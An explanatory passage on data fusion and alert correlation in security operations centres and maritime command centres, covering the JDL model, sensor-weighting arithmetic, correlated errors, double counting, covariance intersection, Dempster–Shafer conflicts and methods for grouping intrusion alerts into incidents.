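# Data fusion for situational awareness in security operations, and the risk of relying on a single AI picture

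## What is a fused operating picture?

A fused operating picture is a single view of a situation, assembled from many streams of data. Security teams use one to watch computer networks, and navies and coastguards use one to watch the sea. AI systems increasingly assemble the picture and write the account that the person on watch reads.

A small break-in shows why security teams combine records from different systems. Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a company's login server records six wrong passwords for one employee's account, then a right one. Four minutes later, the monitoring software on her laptop logs a program that has never run there before. A minute after that, the firewall logs a connection from the laptop to an address new to the company. People often mistype passwords, laptops install updates at night, and programs contact unfamiliar servers for ordinary reasons, so no analyst would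 spend long on any one of these records. But the account and the laptop belong to the same person, and everything happened within five minutes, so the most likely explanation is that somebody guessed the password, started a program and is now controlling it from outside.

Each of those records came from a different *feed*, meaning the stream of data from one sensor, log source or database. *Correlation* is the decision that separate alerts or reports belong to the same event. *Data fusion* is the wider job of combining several feeds into one estimate of what is there and what it is doing, and the *fused picture* is what comes out. (Statisticians use "correlation" for the degree to which two quantities vary together. That is a different idea, and "statistical correlation" is the safer name for it.)

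### In a security operations centre

The laptop would be investigated by a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit research organisation, treats the triage, analysis and investigation of incidents as the core of the job. Other work includes threat intelligence (learning who attacks and how), hunting (looking for intruders that no tool has flagged) and dealing with weaknesses in the organisation's own systems.

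A SOC receives several kinds of data. Network sensors record connections and suspicious traffic. Software on laptops and servers records which programs start and which files change. Login servers, mail gateways and cloud services keep their own logs. Reference databases hold background facts rather than events, such as who owns a machine or which internet addresses criminals have used before. Without these facts, an analyst cannot tell the payroll server from an unimportant test machine.

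All this goes into the security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects, stores and searches a SOC's logs and alerts. Most of what arrives is raw events. The SIEM puts them into a common format, so that a user name in one log can be matched to the same name in another, and runs detection rules on them. A rule might look for five or more failed logins followed by a success. When events match a rule, the SIEM raises an *alert*, a message that something may be wrong. The tools that protect the network and laptops also send the SIEM their own alerts.

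Alerts go into a queue, where a person usually takes over. The security site GBHackers describes the duties of the most junior grade, the Tier 1 analyst, in a page that follows the wording of an older MITRE handbook. She watches the queue, performs *triage* (the first decision on an alert, to close it or to escalate it) and gathers the data and context that a Tier 2 colleague needs to start an in-depth investigation. She also checks that the sensors are still working, because a dead sensor and a quiet network can look the same on a screen. When several alerts seem to have one cause, the analyst or a correlation program groups them into an *incident*, a set of alerts judged to be one attack or event. Correlation programs use methods ranging from simple matching rules to graphs of cause and effect.

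### In a command centre

Military and maritime command centres had this problem first, and most of the theory comes from them. A coastal centre might have radars on headlands, position reports that ships broadcast by radio, cameras on patrol aircraft, and typed intelligence reports. A single radar return gives only a position at one moment. Before the centre can interpret it, it has to make all its feeds use the same clock, map and units. *Data Fusion Lexicon* (White, 1991) calls this step alignment. White published the lexicon for a US defence panel because people in the field kept using the same words for different things.

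The system must then work out which returns belong to which ship. White splits this into association, which calculates how close a report lies to an object already in the system, and correlation, which uses that closeness to decide whether to assign the report to the object. Successive reports assigned to one ship make up a *track*, the record a surveillance system keeps of one moving object. A command centre attaches separate reports to a track roughly as a SOC attaches them to an incident. A new track is tentative. It becomes "firm" once it has had enough updates for the system to treat it as real, and on White's definition the system may then transmit it to other units. People who never saw the radar returns then see a symbol on a map with a heading and perhaps a name.

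Armed forces call the shared version of the fused picture a *common operating picture*. It is meant to show a captain at sea, a headquarters ashore and an aircraft overhead the same tracks under the same labels, so that they don't waste time arguing over which contact is which. The term is looser than it sounds. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, a 2004 conference paper by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, lists "Consistent", "Relevant", "Single Integrated" and "User Defined" as alternatives to "Common". If each user defines the picture, they may not all see the same one, so it is worth asking how much the users of any such system share.

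### The levels of the JDL model

The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) were a committee that oversaw research for the US Department of Defense. In the 1980s their data fusion group drew up the model that most of the field still uses. It sorts fusion problems into numbered levels by what the system estimates. The original had levels 1 to 4, and a revision at the end of the 1990s added level 0. Here each level has an example from the coastal command centre.

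| Level | What the system estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Signal | Patterns in the raw output of a sensor | This radar echo comes from a hull and not from waves |
| 1. Object | The identity, position and movement of one thing | The hull is a trawler, heading north at eight knots |
| 2. Situation | Relations among things | The trawler has met a tanker and lies alongside it |
| 3. Impact | What is likely to follow, and what it would mean for one's own side | The two will drift into protected waters before a patrol boat can reach them |
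| 4. Process | How well the fusion system itself is working | The northern radar's bearings are off by one degree |

Level 3 was first called "threat assessment". Steinberg explains in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that the later name, impact assessment, covers more than threats. Level 4 has caused more trouble. In the original model it also covered the remedy, such as pointing another sensor at the tanker. In *Perspectives on Information Fusion* (2023), the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion, the model's framers now want to separate fusion, which they treat as estimation, from the steering of sensors, which they treat as control. They find that level 4 still fits awkwardly.

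The definition of the field has also become shorter. White's lexicon defined it in terms of refined estimates of position and identity, and complete and timely assessments of situations and threats. The 2023 version is "the process of combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be almost anything. The word "estimate" is important because fusion produces an inference from evidence, and whether adding a sensor improves that inference can be calculated.

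The level numbers are not steps in a sequence, though readers nearly always take them that way. Llinas and colleagues point out that a system can judge impact (level 3) directly from its estimate of a single ship (level 1). The same thing can also be the subject of several levels at once. An infantry brigade, for example, is one object to a distant headquarters and a situation to someone tracing how its parts relate. According to ISIF, machine learning methods may also infer a situation directly from measurements, skipping the levels between. If a system never forms an explicit estimate of each ship, anyone checking its result has no such estimates to examine.

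The labels are also inconsistent. In *Reclassifying Fusion*, a preprint that draws on a catalogue of 1,647 fusion methods, Passmore counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, so "Level 2" can mean situation assessment to one writer and combining image features to another. Passmore is promoting a replacement scheme and has a reason to make the old ones look bad, but the model's framers more or less concede the point. They call the term "levels" potentially misleading and say of the whole model, "We made it up." The model is best read as a list of questions that users may need to answer with a fused picture.

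### From radar to intrusion detection

Tim Bass applied the model to computer networks. His 1999 article with Gruber, *a glimpse into the future of id* ("id" is intrusion detection), starts from air traffic control. A controller keeps aircraft apart by combining radar data from the last few seconds with longer-term knowledge such as routes and weather. Bass and Gruber expected that network defenders would eventually work in much the same way, with packet sniffers and system logs in place of radar. A network defender wants to know the intruder's identity, the rate of attack and the target, much as a missile defence crew wants to know a warhead's origin, speed and target.

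Bass gave the full mapping in 2000. At level 0 the system filters and calibrates raw observations. At level 1 it aligns them in time, weights them by importance and pairs those that seem to belong together. At level 2 it looks for groups that behave in a coordinated way, for instance by sharing an origin, a target or a rate of attack. At level 3 it compares the groups with known attack patterns and the organisation's security policy, and at level 4 it directs more processing towards whatever now looks suspicious. In the break-in above, recognising the three records as one intrusion is level 2, and warning that the payroll server may be next would be level 3.

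Bass recognised that the analogy with radar is weak in one respect. A computer can calculate the distance in metres between two radar returns, but there is no such distance between two log entries. It has to judge how close they are from something else, such as a shared address, network path, session or style of behaviour. An intruder can also change address halfway through an attack, whereas a trawler cannot suddenly move fifty miles.

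Data volume is another difficulty. Bass and Gruber estimate that a router handling 100,000 packets a second, with only 14 bytes logged for each, yields about 1.4 megabytes of data every second from a single sensor. They propose reducing the data at the sensor before sending it on. This is sensible, but it removes part of the record of what happened on the network before fusion begins. They offer a forecast and a framework, without an experiment to support them.

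### The world, the picture and the operator

*Situational awareness* refers to what the person looking at the screen understands about the situation. The standard account comes from Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, summarises her definition as three levels: perceiving what is present in some stretch of time and space, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will come next. An analyst who notices all three records from the laptop has perception. If she sees that they together indicate a break-in on a payroll clerk's machine, she has comprehension, and if she expects the intruder to try the payroll server next, she has projection. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies attention and working memory as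 critical limits on situational awareness, which is one reason to hope that a machine that joins some of the records will help.

Critics have complained that the idea of situational awareness is circular. Investigators infer from a pilot's mistake that he had lost awareness, and then use the loss of awareness to explain the mistake. The criticism is reasonable whenever nobody measured awareness separately from the outcome.

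Endsley's levels closely resemble levels 1 to 3 of the JDL model, but they describe what a person knows, while the JDL levels describe estimates on a display or in a file, whether computed by a system or by people. The resemblance can mislead, because even a flawless situation assessment doesn't make anyone aware of the situation if nobody reads it.

The world, the fused picture of it, and the operator's understanding are three different things, but the field's vocabulary tends to blur them. White lists "track" both as a series of contacts on a plotting board and as the actual path of a ship or aircraft, so one word covers the record and the thing itself. He also defines a "tactical picture" as data combined "into an understanding of the operational environment", as though the understanding were in the display. The US Navy met the same confusion when it used the JDL model to integrate its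 command and combat systems. According to ISIF, people there used "entity" and "object" interchangeably, while software engineers used "entity" for the real thing and "object" for its representation in the machine.

The picture and the analyst's understanding can each be wrong about the world, and one can be wrong while the other is right. In the laptop example, the employee may have been travelling, mistyped her password in a hotel room and installed a conference app that contacted its maker. The SIEM shows an intrusion, but the analyst calls her, hears the explanation and realises that the picture is wrong. Alternatively, the break-in may be real and the SIEM may have grouped the alerts correctly, but the analyst has closed forty similar groups this week, all caused by software updates, and he closes this one too.

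The hardest case is when the analyst reads the picture correctly but the picture is misleading. Suppose the intruder gets the password right the first time, switches off the laptop's monitoring software and sends his traffic through a website that the staff use every day. The screen shows an ordinary login, so the analyst concludes that nothing is going on. He could answer every question about the screen correctly, but Endsley's definition of situational awareness concerns the environment, and he is wrong about that.

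## When does combining sensors reduce uncertainty?

Combining two sensors reduces uncertainty when each supplies evidence that the other lacks. The gain depends on how accurate the sensors are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. A manufacturer can state a sensor's accuracy, but shared mistakes depend on which sensors a site has and how it has connected them, so someone at the site has to check for them. Without that check, the usual formulas for combining sensors give wrong answers.

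### Two measurements of one distance

Suppose a radar measures a ship's distance as 1,000 m and a camera measures it as 1,060 m. The radar's errors have a standard deviation of 30 m, so if they follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of its readings fall within 30 m of the true distance. The camera's errors have a standard deviation of 60 m. The simplest way to combine the two readings is to average them, but this gives the less precise camera as much weight as the radar. A better method is to give the radar's reading a weight w and the camera's a weight 1 − w, and choose the w that makes the combined estimate most accurate.

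The search uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation: 900 for the radar and 3,600 for the camera. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the weighted average has a variance of

900w² + 3,600(1 − w)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 900w = 3,600(1 − w), so w is 0.8. The fused distance is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,060 = 1,012 m. Its variance is 720 m², so its standard deviation is about 27 m. The plain average would have a standard deviation of about 34 m, which is worse than the radar alone.

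The method is called *inverse-variance weighting* because each sensor's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance. One divided by the variance also measures how much information a sensor provides, and these amounts add up: 1/900 + 1/3,600 = 1/720. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fused variance is always smaller than the better sensor's own. A poor sensor does no harm as long as the system weights it by its true variance, but it may not help much. Adding the camera reduced the radar's uncertainty from 30 m to 27 m, whereas adding a second independent radar of the same quality would have reduced it to 21 m.

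The errors also have to average to zero. If the radar reads 50 m too far on every sweep, the fused distance will be 40 m too far, and the reported uncertainty of 27 m won't change. Gammelli and colleagues suggest estimating the offset along with the ship's position. This works only if another feed doesn't have the same offset.

### Repeating the step as the ship moves

A *Kalman filter* applies the same weighting repeatedly as an object moves. The prediction step projects the last estimate forward in time and increases its variance, since the object may have turned or changed speed. The update step averages this prediction with the new sensor reading, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

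Suppose the ship is approaching at 8 m per second. After ten seconds, the filter moves the estimate from 1,012 m to 932 m. If its designers add 180 to the variance to allow for possible manoeuvres, the variance rises from 720 to 900. The radar now gives 950 m, also with a variance of 900, so the filter weights the two equally. The new estimate is 941 m, with a standard deviation of about 21 m. After enough readings, the standard deviation levels off because each reading removes only as much uncertainty as the ship's movement has added since the last one.

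The gap between a reading and the prediction is called the *innovation*, and the system can use it to check itself. Here the gap is 18 m, and the two variances together imply a typical gap of about 42 m, so nothing looks wrong. If the radar had given 1,400 m, the gap would have been eleven times the typical size, and a sensible system would reject the reading or check whether it came from a different ship. A filter without this check would put the ship at 1,166 m and still report a standard deviation of 21 m, because the reported uncertainty depends only on the variances the designers entered, not on whether the readings agree.

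Gammelli and colleagues also recommend watching the innovations over time. If they stay too large, a noise figure, a timestamp or an assumption about independence is probably wrong. But an error common to both sensors can pass this check, because sensors that make the same mistake agree with each other.

### One alarm and two alarms

Much of the evidence in a SOC is a yes or a no, and for this the calculation is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds:

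odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An alarm's likelihood ratio is the share of attacks that trigger the detector divided by the share of harmless events that trigger it. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and fires on 1% of harmless events. The odds of an attack are 1 to 999 before the alarm. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives odds of 90 to 999 after it, a probability of about 8%. Counting events gives the same answer, since in a million events the 1,000 attacks would set off 900 alarms and the 999,000 harmless events would set off 9,990.

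If a second detector with the same rates works independently and also fires, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 8,100 to 999, a probability of about 89%. If it works but doesn't fire, the likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 99%, or about 0.1, and the probability of an attack drops below 1%. If it is dead, its silence should leave the odds at 90 to 999.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the detectors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether an event is an attack, one detector's output gives no further information about the other's. They don't have to be independent in general, since two good detectors will often fire together because both respond to attacks. The problem arises when they also fire together on harmless events.

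In the extreme case, the second alarm only repeats the first, as when one product forwards another's alert under its own name. The probability of an attack is then still 8%, but a system that multiplies the ratios reports 89%.

Most cases are less extreme. Suppose the second detector is a separate product, but software updates trigger false alarms in both. When the first raises a false alarm, the second now does so half the time, instead of 1% of the time. The second likelihood ratio is then 90% divided by 50%, or 1.8, and two alarms together mean a 14% chance of an attack. If the second detector repeats only a tenth of the first one's false alarms, the chance is 45%, still about half the figure shown in the picture. The benefit of buying from two vendors therefore depends on how often their products raise the same false alarm.

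### The base rate

Many people find the 8% surprisingly low for a detector that catches 90% of attacks. Judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are is the *base-rate fallacy*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated the effect of this rarity for a small site with a couple of dozen users. He assumed that the site's computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day and that there are two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If ten records make one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and two of them are hostile.

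If a detector at this site caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. The share of intrusions caught has much less effect on this percentage. Lowering that share from 100% to 70%, at the lower false alarm rate, only reduces the 66% to 58%.

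Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found that anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behaviour, raised false alarms at least ten times too often. A few other systems came close to meeting it, but he doubted that the results would carry over to real networks. He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on studies of power stations and paper mills. He acknowledges that his intrusion figures are assumptions, and the detectors date from the 1990s, but the arithmetic still holds for any SOC that substitutes its own figures.

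Fusion is one way to meet such a strict requirement. Suppose that Axelsson's site has two independent detectors, each of which catches 70% of intrusions and misfires on one harmless event in 1,000. An alarm from one detector has a 1.4% chance of being real, but when both fire the chance is about 91%. However, a site that responds only when both fire will catch 49% of intrusions instead of 70%. The 91% again assumes that the detectors' false alarms are independent. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that false alarms deserve as deep an analysis as real detections. Such an analysis would show anyone who fuses alerts which tools misfire together and on what.

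### Why more sources may not help

The same problem affects measurements. Take n equally good sources, each with variance s², and let r be the statistical correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum has n terms of s², one for each source, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of different sources. An average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

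variance of the average = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

As n grows, the 1/n part shrinks towards zero and the rest approaches rs², so adding more sources of the same kind cannot reduce the variance of the average below that value. The table gives the standard deviation of the average when each source has a standard deviation of 30 m.

| Number of sources | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
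| 1 | 30 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 4 | 15 m | 20 m | 24 m |
| 10 | 9 m | 17 m | 22 m |
| 100 | 3 m | 15 m | 21 m |
| Unlimited | 0 m | 15 m | 21 m |

If the errors of a hundred sources have a correlation of 0.25, averaging them gives a slightly worse estimate than averaging four independent sources. Each error can be split into a private part and a part common to all the sources, and averaging reduces only the private part. For example, if ten radars take their own positions from the same faulty chart, they will all misplace the ship in the same direction, and averaging their readings will not remove that error.

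When one sensor is better than the other, a shared error can make fusion harmful. In the radar and camera example, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a variance of 720 + 576r, where r is the correlation between the two sensors' errors. Once r exceeds about 0.31, this is more than the radar's own variance of 900, so using the radar alone would be better. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the true standard deviation is 36 m, while the picture shows 27 m. If r were known, the system could use better weights. At r = 0.5, the best weight for the camera is zero.

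One cannot find r by studying each sensor separately. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives an example of two sources whose errors have the same spread in every direction but are independent. In his opposite example, the main errors of the two sources point in perpendicular directions, but one component of each is 90% correlated with the other's. Measuring the dependence requires the errors of both sensors on the same object at the same time, in cases where the truth is known, such as a ship with a surveyed position or an incident that investigators have confirmed. Graf warns that independence routinely fails when several machines observe a shared world, which is where people most want to combine their estimates.

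### Double counting

*Double counting* means treating one piece of evidence that arrives by two routes as two independent pieces. It is a particular danger in networks where each site makes its own estimate and passes it on, because a site may receive its own evidence back without recognising it. These networks use less bandwidth than sending all raw data to one centre, and they have no single centre whose failure would stop the whole network.

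Suppose station A's radar estimates that a ship is 1,000 m away, with a variance of 900 m². Station A sends this estimate to station B, which has no sensor of its own and sends it back. If station A treats the returned estimate as independent, it combines the two and gets a variance of 450 m². Each further exchange halves the variance again. After ten rounds, the picture shows the ship at 1,000 m with a standard deviation of less than 1 m, although the only evidence is still one radar reading with a standard deviation of 30 m.

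*State Estimation* (2026) describes two connected robots that pass their estimates back and forth in this way, and calls it "circular reasoning". It defines an estimate as consistent when its stated variance is no smaller than its true variance, so station A's estimate is inconsistent after the first exchange. Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion*, call the problem "data incest" and note that tracking common information is cumbersome and sometimes impossible. An estimate usually arrives as a position and a variance, with no list of the readings behind it. If the network contains loops, the same reading can also come back by several routes and at different times.

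A SOC can also mistake copied reference data for independent evidence. Suppose one company reports an internet address as malicious and three threat lists copy the entry. An analyst who finds the address in all four sources still has only one independent report.

### Covariance intersection

With a single sensor, a designer can be cautious by overstating its variance. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) explains that an unknown correlation has no comparable safe value, so assuming a high one is not necessarily cautious.

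Suppose the designer assumes that the radar and camera errors have a correlation of 0.9. Under this assumption, the camera's error is mostly a larger copy of the radar's, so the camera's higher reading suggests that both have read too high. The best weights become 1.57 for the radar and −0.57 for the camera. The system puts the ship at 966 m and reports a standard deviation of 22 m, even lower than before. If the errors are actually independent, the true standard deviation is 58 m.

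Julier and Uhlmann proposed a different approach in 1997, *covariance intersection*. It weights the information from the two sources by shares that add up to one. For a single distance, the formula is

1/variance = ω/900 + (1 − ω)/3,600

where the system chooses the ω between 0 and 1 that makes the variance smallest. Ordinary fusion would count both sources in full. Here the right-hand side can never exceed 1/900, and it reaches that value at ω = 1, with all the weight on the radar. The fused estimate is therefore 1,000 m with a standard deviation of 30 m, and covariance intersection claims no gain from the camera.

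The method gains nothing from the camera because it must be safe for every possible correlation, and if the correlation is 0.5, the camera adds no information. The method also prevents the two stations from becoming more certain by passing the same estimate back and forth. Combining two variances of 900 gives 900 for any ω, so the estimate stays the same however many times it comes back.

In teaching slides on what they call safe fusion, Gustafsson and Hendeby describe an even simpler precaution, which is to use only the better of the two estimates. For a single distance, covariance intersection does the same. It improves on using one estimate when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose the radar is accurate to 30 m in distance but only 120 m sideways, and a different camera is accurate to 120 m in distance and 30 m sideways. With equal shares, covariance intersection gives about 41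 m in both directions, which is slightly worse than each sensor's 30 m but far better than its 120 m.

The method is safe, but it gives up real gains when the sources are independent. In the last example, ordinary fusion of independent sensors would have given 29 m in both directions. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the best possible guarantee for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation, though it may not for three or more. Designers often have partial knowledge, for instance that two stations share one source of noise and no others. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024) describes fusion without any such knowledge as a mature subject and fusion with partial knowledge as one that researchers are still working out.

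Covariance intersection also assumes that each incoming variance is correct. If a station counts a reading twice before sending its estimate, the receiving station cannot correct the error.

### When the sources disagree

Bayes' rule has no separate way to record that a source lacks information. *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, provides one. It gives each source a total belief of 1, part of which can go to a group of possibilities without being divided among them. For example, a radar's output might assign 0.6 to "trawler" and 0.4 to "any ship", while a camera's output assigns 0.5 to each.

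Dempster's rule of combination multiplies each belief from one source by each belief from the other, and assigns the product to whatever the two beliefs have in common. "Trawler" and "any ship" have "trawler" in common, so their product goes to "trawler". If one source assigns 0.6 to "trawler" and 0.4 to "any ship", and the other assigns 0.5 to each, only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 remains on "any ship", and "trawler" gets 0.8.

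Some pairs have nothing in common, such as "trawler" and "tanker". The rule discards their products and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again. In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh showed how this can go wrong, using an example of two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives meningitis 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The only diagnosis they have in common is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

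Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion completely by giving it exactly zero, and her colleague did the same with meningitis. If both are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, assuming the two opinions are independent evidence and the three diagnoses start out equally likely. The logic is correct, but no real sensor or doctor is perfectly reliable. When two of them contradict each other almost completely, the most likely explanation is that one of them is wrong.

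The system can allow for this before it combines anything. Suppose each doctor is reliable nine times in ten. The system multiplies each doctor's beliefs by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to "any diagnosis". This small, realistic doubt about the sources is enough to remove the absurd result, and the same rule now gives 47% to meningitis, 47% to concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% to no diagnosis in particular.

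In 1987, Ronald Yager proposed changing the rule so that the conflicting share goes to "unknown" instead of disappearing. In Zadeh's example of the doctors, this leaves 0.9999 on "unknown". Philippe Smets kept the conflict as a separate quantity that the user can read. Dempster's original rule gives the person in charge a confident diagnosis that hides the doctors' disagreement, whereas either of these methods shows it, so she can order another test.

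If a radar puts a ship at 1,000 m and a camera puts it at 1,400 m, inverse-variance weighting gives an estimate of 1,080 m, which neither sensor supports. The stated uncertainty is still 27 m, the same as if the sensors had agreed. If the system also shows the 400 m gap, the operator can check whether one sensor has failed, whether the two sensors are tracking different ships, or whether somebody is feeding one of them false data.

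## How are separate alerts joined into one incident?

The calculations for combining sensors assume that both readings concern the same ship. A SOC rarely knows this about its alerts. It may receive thousands without knowing how many attacks are under way, so its correlation system has to work out which alerts belong to the same attack.

Most systems join alerts in stages. They convert the alerts to one format, remove duplicates, add facts about the machines and users, group the alerts that seem related, rank the groups and show the top ones to an analyst. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) is the classic account. It divides the work into ten components and applies them to seven collections of alerts, though several collections lacked data that some components needed.

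Their running example is a break-in to a server that runs Linux and the web software Apache. The sensors around it produce seven alerts.

| Alert | Report | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A worm attacks the server with a method that works only on Microsoft's web software | Marks it as irrelevant, since the server runs Linux |
| 2 and 3 | Two sensors report the same port scan, a search for services that might be open to attack | Merges them as duplicates |
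| 4 | An attack on Apache crosses the network | Joins it to the scan, which had the same source and target |
| 5 | Apache's own log shows signs of an attack | Joins it to alert 4, because Apache listens on the port that the attacker used |
| 6 and 7 | Someone on the server tries twice to gain administrator rights | Merges the two attempts and adds them as the last step of the break-in |

The analyst then sees one high-priority incident that runs from the scan to the attempt on administrator rights.

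### Preparing the alerts

Different products often give the same attack different names, so Valeur and colleagues first use a lookup table to translate the name in each alert into a common one. They also fill in missing fields. If an alert doesn't include the time of the attack, they use the time the sensor detected it or, failing that, the time the alert was written, sent or received. An alert that spent a minute in a queue could therefore get the wrong time and fail to match its duplicate. They saw no such errors, but all their sensors had synchronised clocks.

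This stage doesn't shorten the list, but later stages depend on it. In one collection, the system found six multistep attacks when each alert was labeled with its type of attack, and none without the labels. In another, from a US Air Force network, it found none although there were probably many, and an analyst would have seen the same screen if there had been no such attacks. The scan alerts in that collection had lost their target addresses, apparently because of an export error.

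Next, the system removes duplicates. It treats two alerts as duplicates if they come from different sensors within two seconds of each other and agree on every field that both contain. A shorter window would miss some duplicates, and a longer one would merge separate attacks. Valeur and colleagues chose two seconds by trying a value and inspecting the results. The step removed 28% of the alerts from a hacking contest where two sensors watched most of the traffic, but very few elsewhere.

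The system can then add context. It can look up what a machine does and which software it runs in an inventory, and check a staff directory to see whether the person logging in at 2 a.m. works nights or is on leave. Context can also show whether an attack could have worked. Valeur and colleagues connected two machines to the internet as bait for ten days and collected 185,185 alerts about the Linux one. After each alert, their system tested whether the machine had the weakness the attack needed, and it marked 97.3% of the alerts as failed attacks. It had tests for 553 of the 642 types of attack that occurred and labelled the rest "unknown".

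Testing a live machine uses its resources and can crash a service. Looking up its software in an inventory is safer, but the inventory may be out of date. If someone installed a vulnerable program and didn't record it, the system will label a successful attack on that program as irrelevant.

### Grouping by similarity

A simple way to group alerts is to score how alike they are. Valdes and Skinner (2001), in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, compare each new alert with the existing groups, feature by feature. Every feature gets a score between 0 and 1 and a weight, which expresses how strongly one would expect that feature to match if the alerts belonged together. An attacker can forge the source address in some kinds of attack, for example, so it gets a low weight there. The overall similarity is the weighted average:

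similarity = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

Suppose one sensor reports a scan of a server, and a few minutes later another reports suspicious use of that server from the address the scan came from.

| Feature | Score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Target | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Attack class | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 2.14 |

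The similarity is 2.14 / 2.5 = 0.856. If the threshold for merging is 0.8, the system merges the two alerts. The 0.4 is the value Valdes and Skinner give to a probe followed by suspicious use. They set the values in their table by their own judgement, and the table is not symmetrical because an attack can progress from one class to another more easily than in reverse.

An operator can also set a minimum score for any feature. If attack class had to score at least 0.5, the system would reject this match regardless of the average. Without such minimums, high scores on a few features can outweigh a serious mismatch on another.

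The method needs no description of particular attacks, so it takes little work to set up, but it does need the alerts' fields to be filled in. When either alert lacks a feature, the formula leaves that feature out of both sums. If the second alert had no attack class, the similarity would rise from 0.856 to 0.97, so a less informative alert would look like a better match.

Over three weeks of live traffic, Valdes and Skinner's system combined 4,439 alerts into 604 groups, a reduction of 86%, although in their summary they claim only a half to two-thirds for live traffic. One group was a slow scan of eleven machines that lasted nearly six days and came from two apparently neighbouring addresses. An analyst reading the alerts one at a time could easily have missed it.

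The size of the reduction is a poor measure of whether the groups are right, because a system that put every alert into a single incident would achieve the largest reduction possible. Valeur and colleagues had no answer key detailed enough to score each stage, so they checked the groups by hand.

### False merges and false splits

Suppose 400 employees of a supplier use a company's ordering website, and the supplier sends all their traffic through one gateway, so every connection reaches the website from the same address. An infected computer at the supplier scans the website. A few minutes later, an employee on a different computer downloads an unusual number of old orders to prepare for an audit. The scores are the same as in the table, so the system merges the alerts at 0.856 and reports that one intruder scanned the website and then took its data.

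Reducing the source's weight from 0.8 to 0.2 when it is a known gateway still leaves a similarity of 0.81, and ignoring the source completely lowers it to 0.79, just under the threshold. Comparing user accounts would be better, but the infected computer never logged in, so its alert has no account to compare. The supplier's gateway log is the only record of which computer made which connection, and the company's SOC probably doesn't have it.

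A false merge also makes further ones more likely. Valdes and Skinner's system lists all the sources and targets in each group, and its score for two lists is roughly the share of the shorter list that also appears in the longer one. A new alert about one server gets a full target score from any group that already includes that server, so larger groups match more alerts.

The opposite error is to split one attack into several incidents. In Valdes and Skinner's system, the time score drops to 0.5 after an hour. If the intruder in the table waits until the next day before using the server, the similarity falls to 0.76 and the system starts a new group. If he also returns from a different address, the similarity falls to 0.44. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would group the alerts together in the first case, but it would also merge the gateway alerts again, even with the source ignored.

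Valeur and colleagues allow 20 minutes between one step of an attack and the next, where the steps are a scan, a break-in and a gain of administrator rights. The clock restarts with each step, so the alerts from a long attack can still be joined into one incident. If the intruder waits half an hour after each step, the system won't connect them.

A longer window takes proportionally more memory. At ten alerts a second, a 20-minute window holds 12,000 alerts and a one-week window holds about six million. A long window may also make a system react too late if it analyses each window as a batch, as Maosa, Ouazzane and Ghanem (2024) point out in *A Hierarchical Security Event Correlation Model for Real-Time Threat Detection and Response*.

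Either error can mislead an analyst. After a false merge, she may phone the supplier, hear about the audit and close the whole incident, including the scan from the infected computer. After a false split, she may see three minor alerts on different days and have no reason to connect them.

### Grouping by cause and consequence

Another method links alerts when one attack could have prepared the way for another. Someone writes down the prerequisites and consequences of every type of alert. The thesis *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences* defines a prerequisite as what must be true for the attack to succeed, and a consequence as what may be true if it does.

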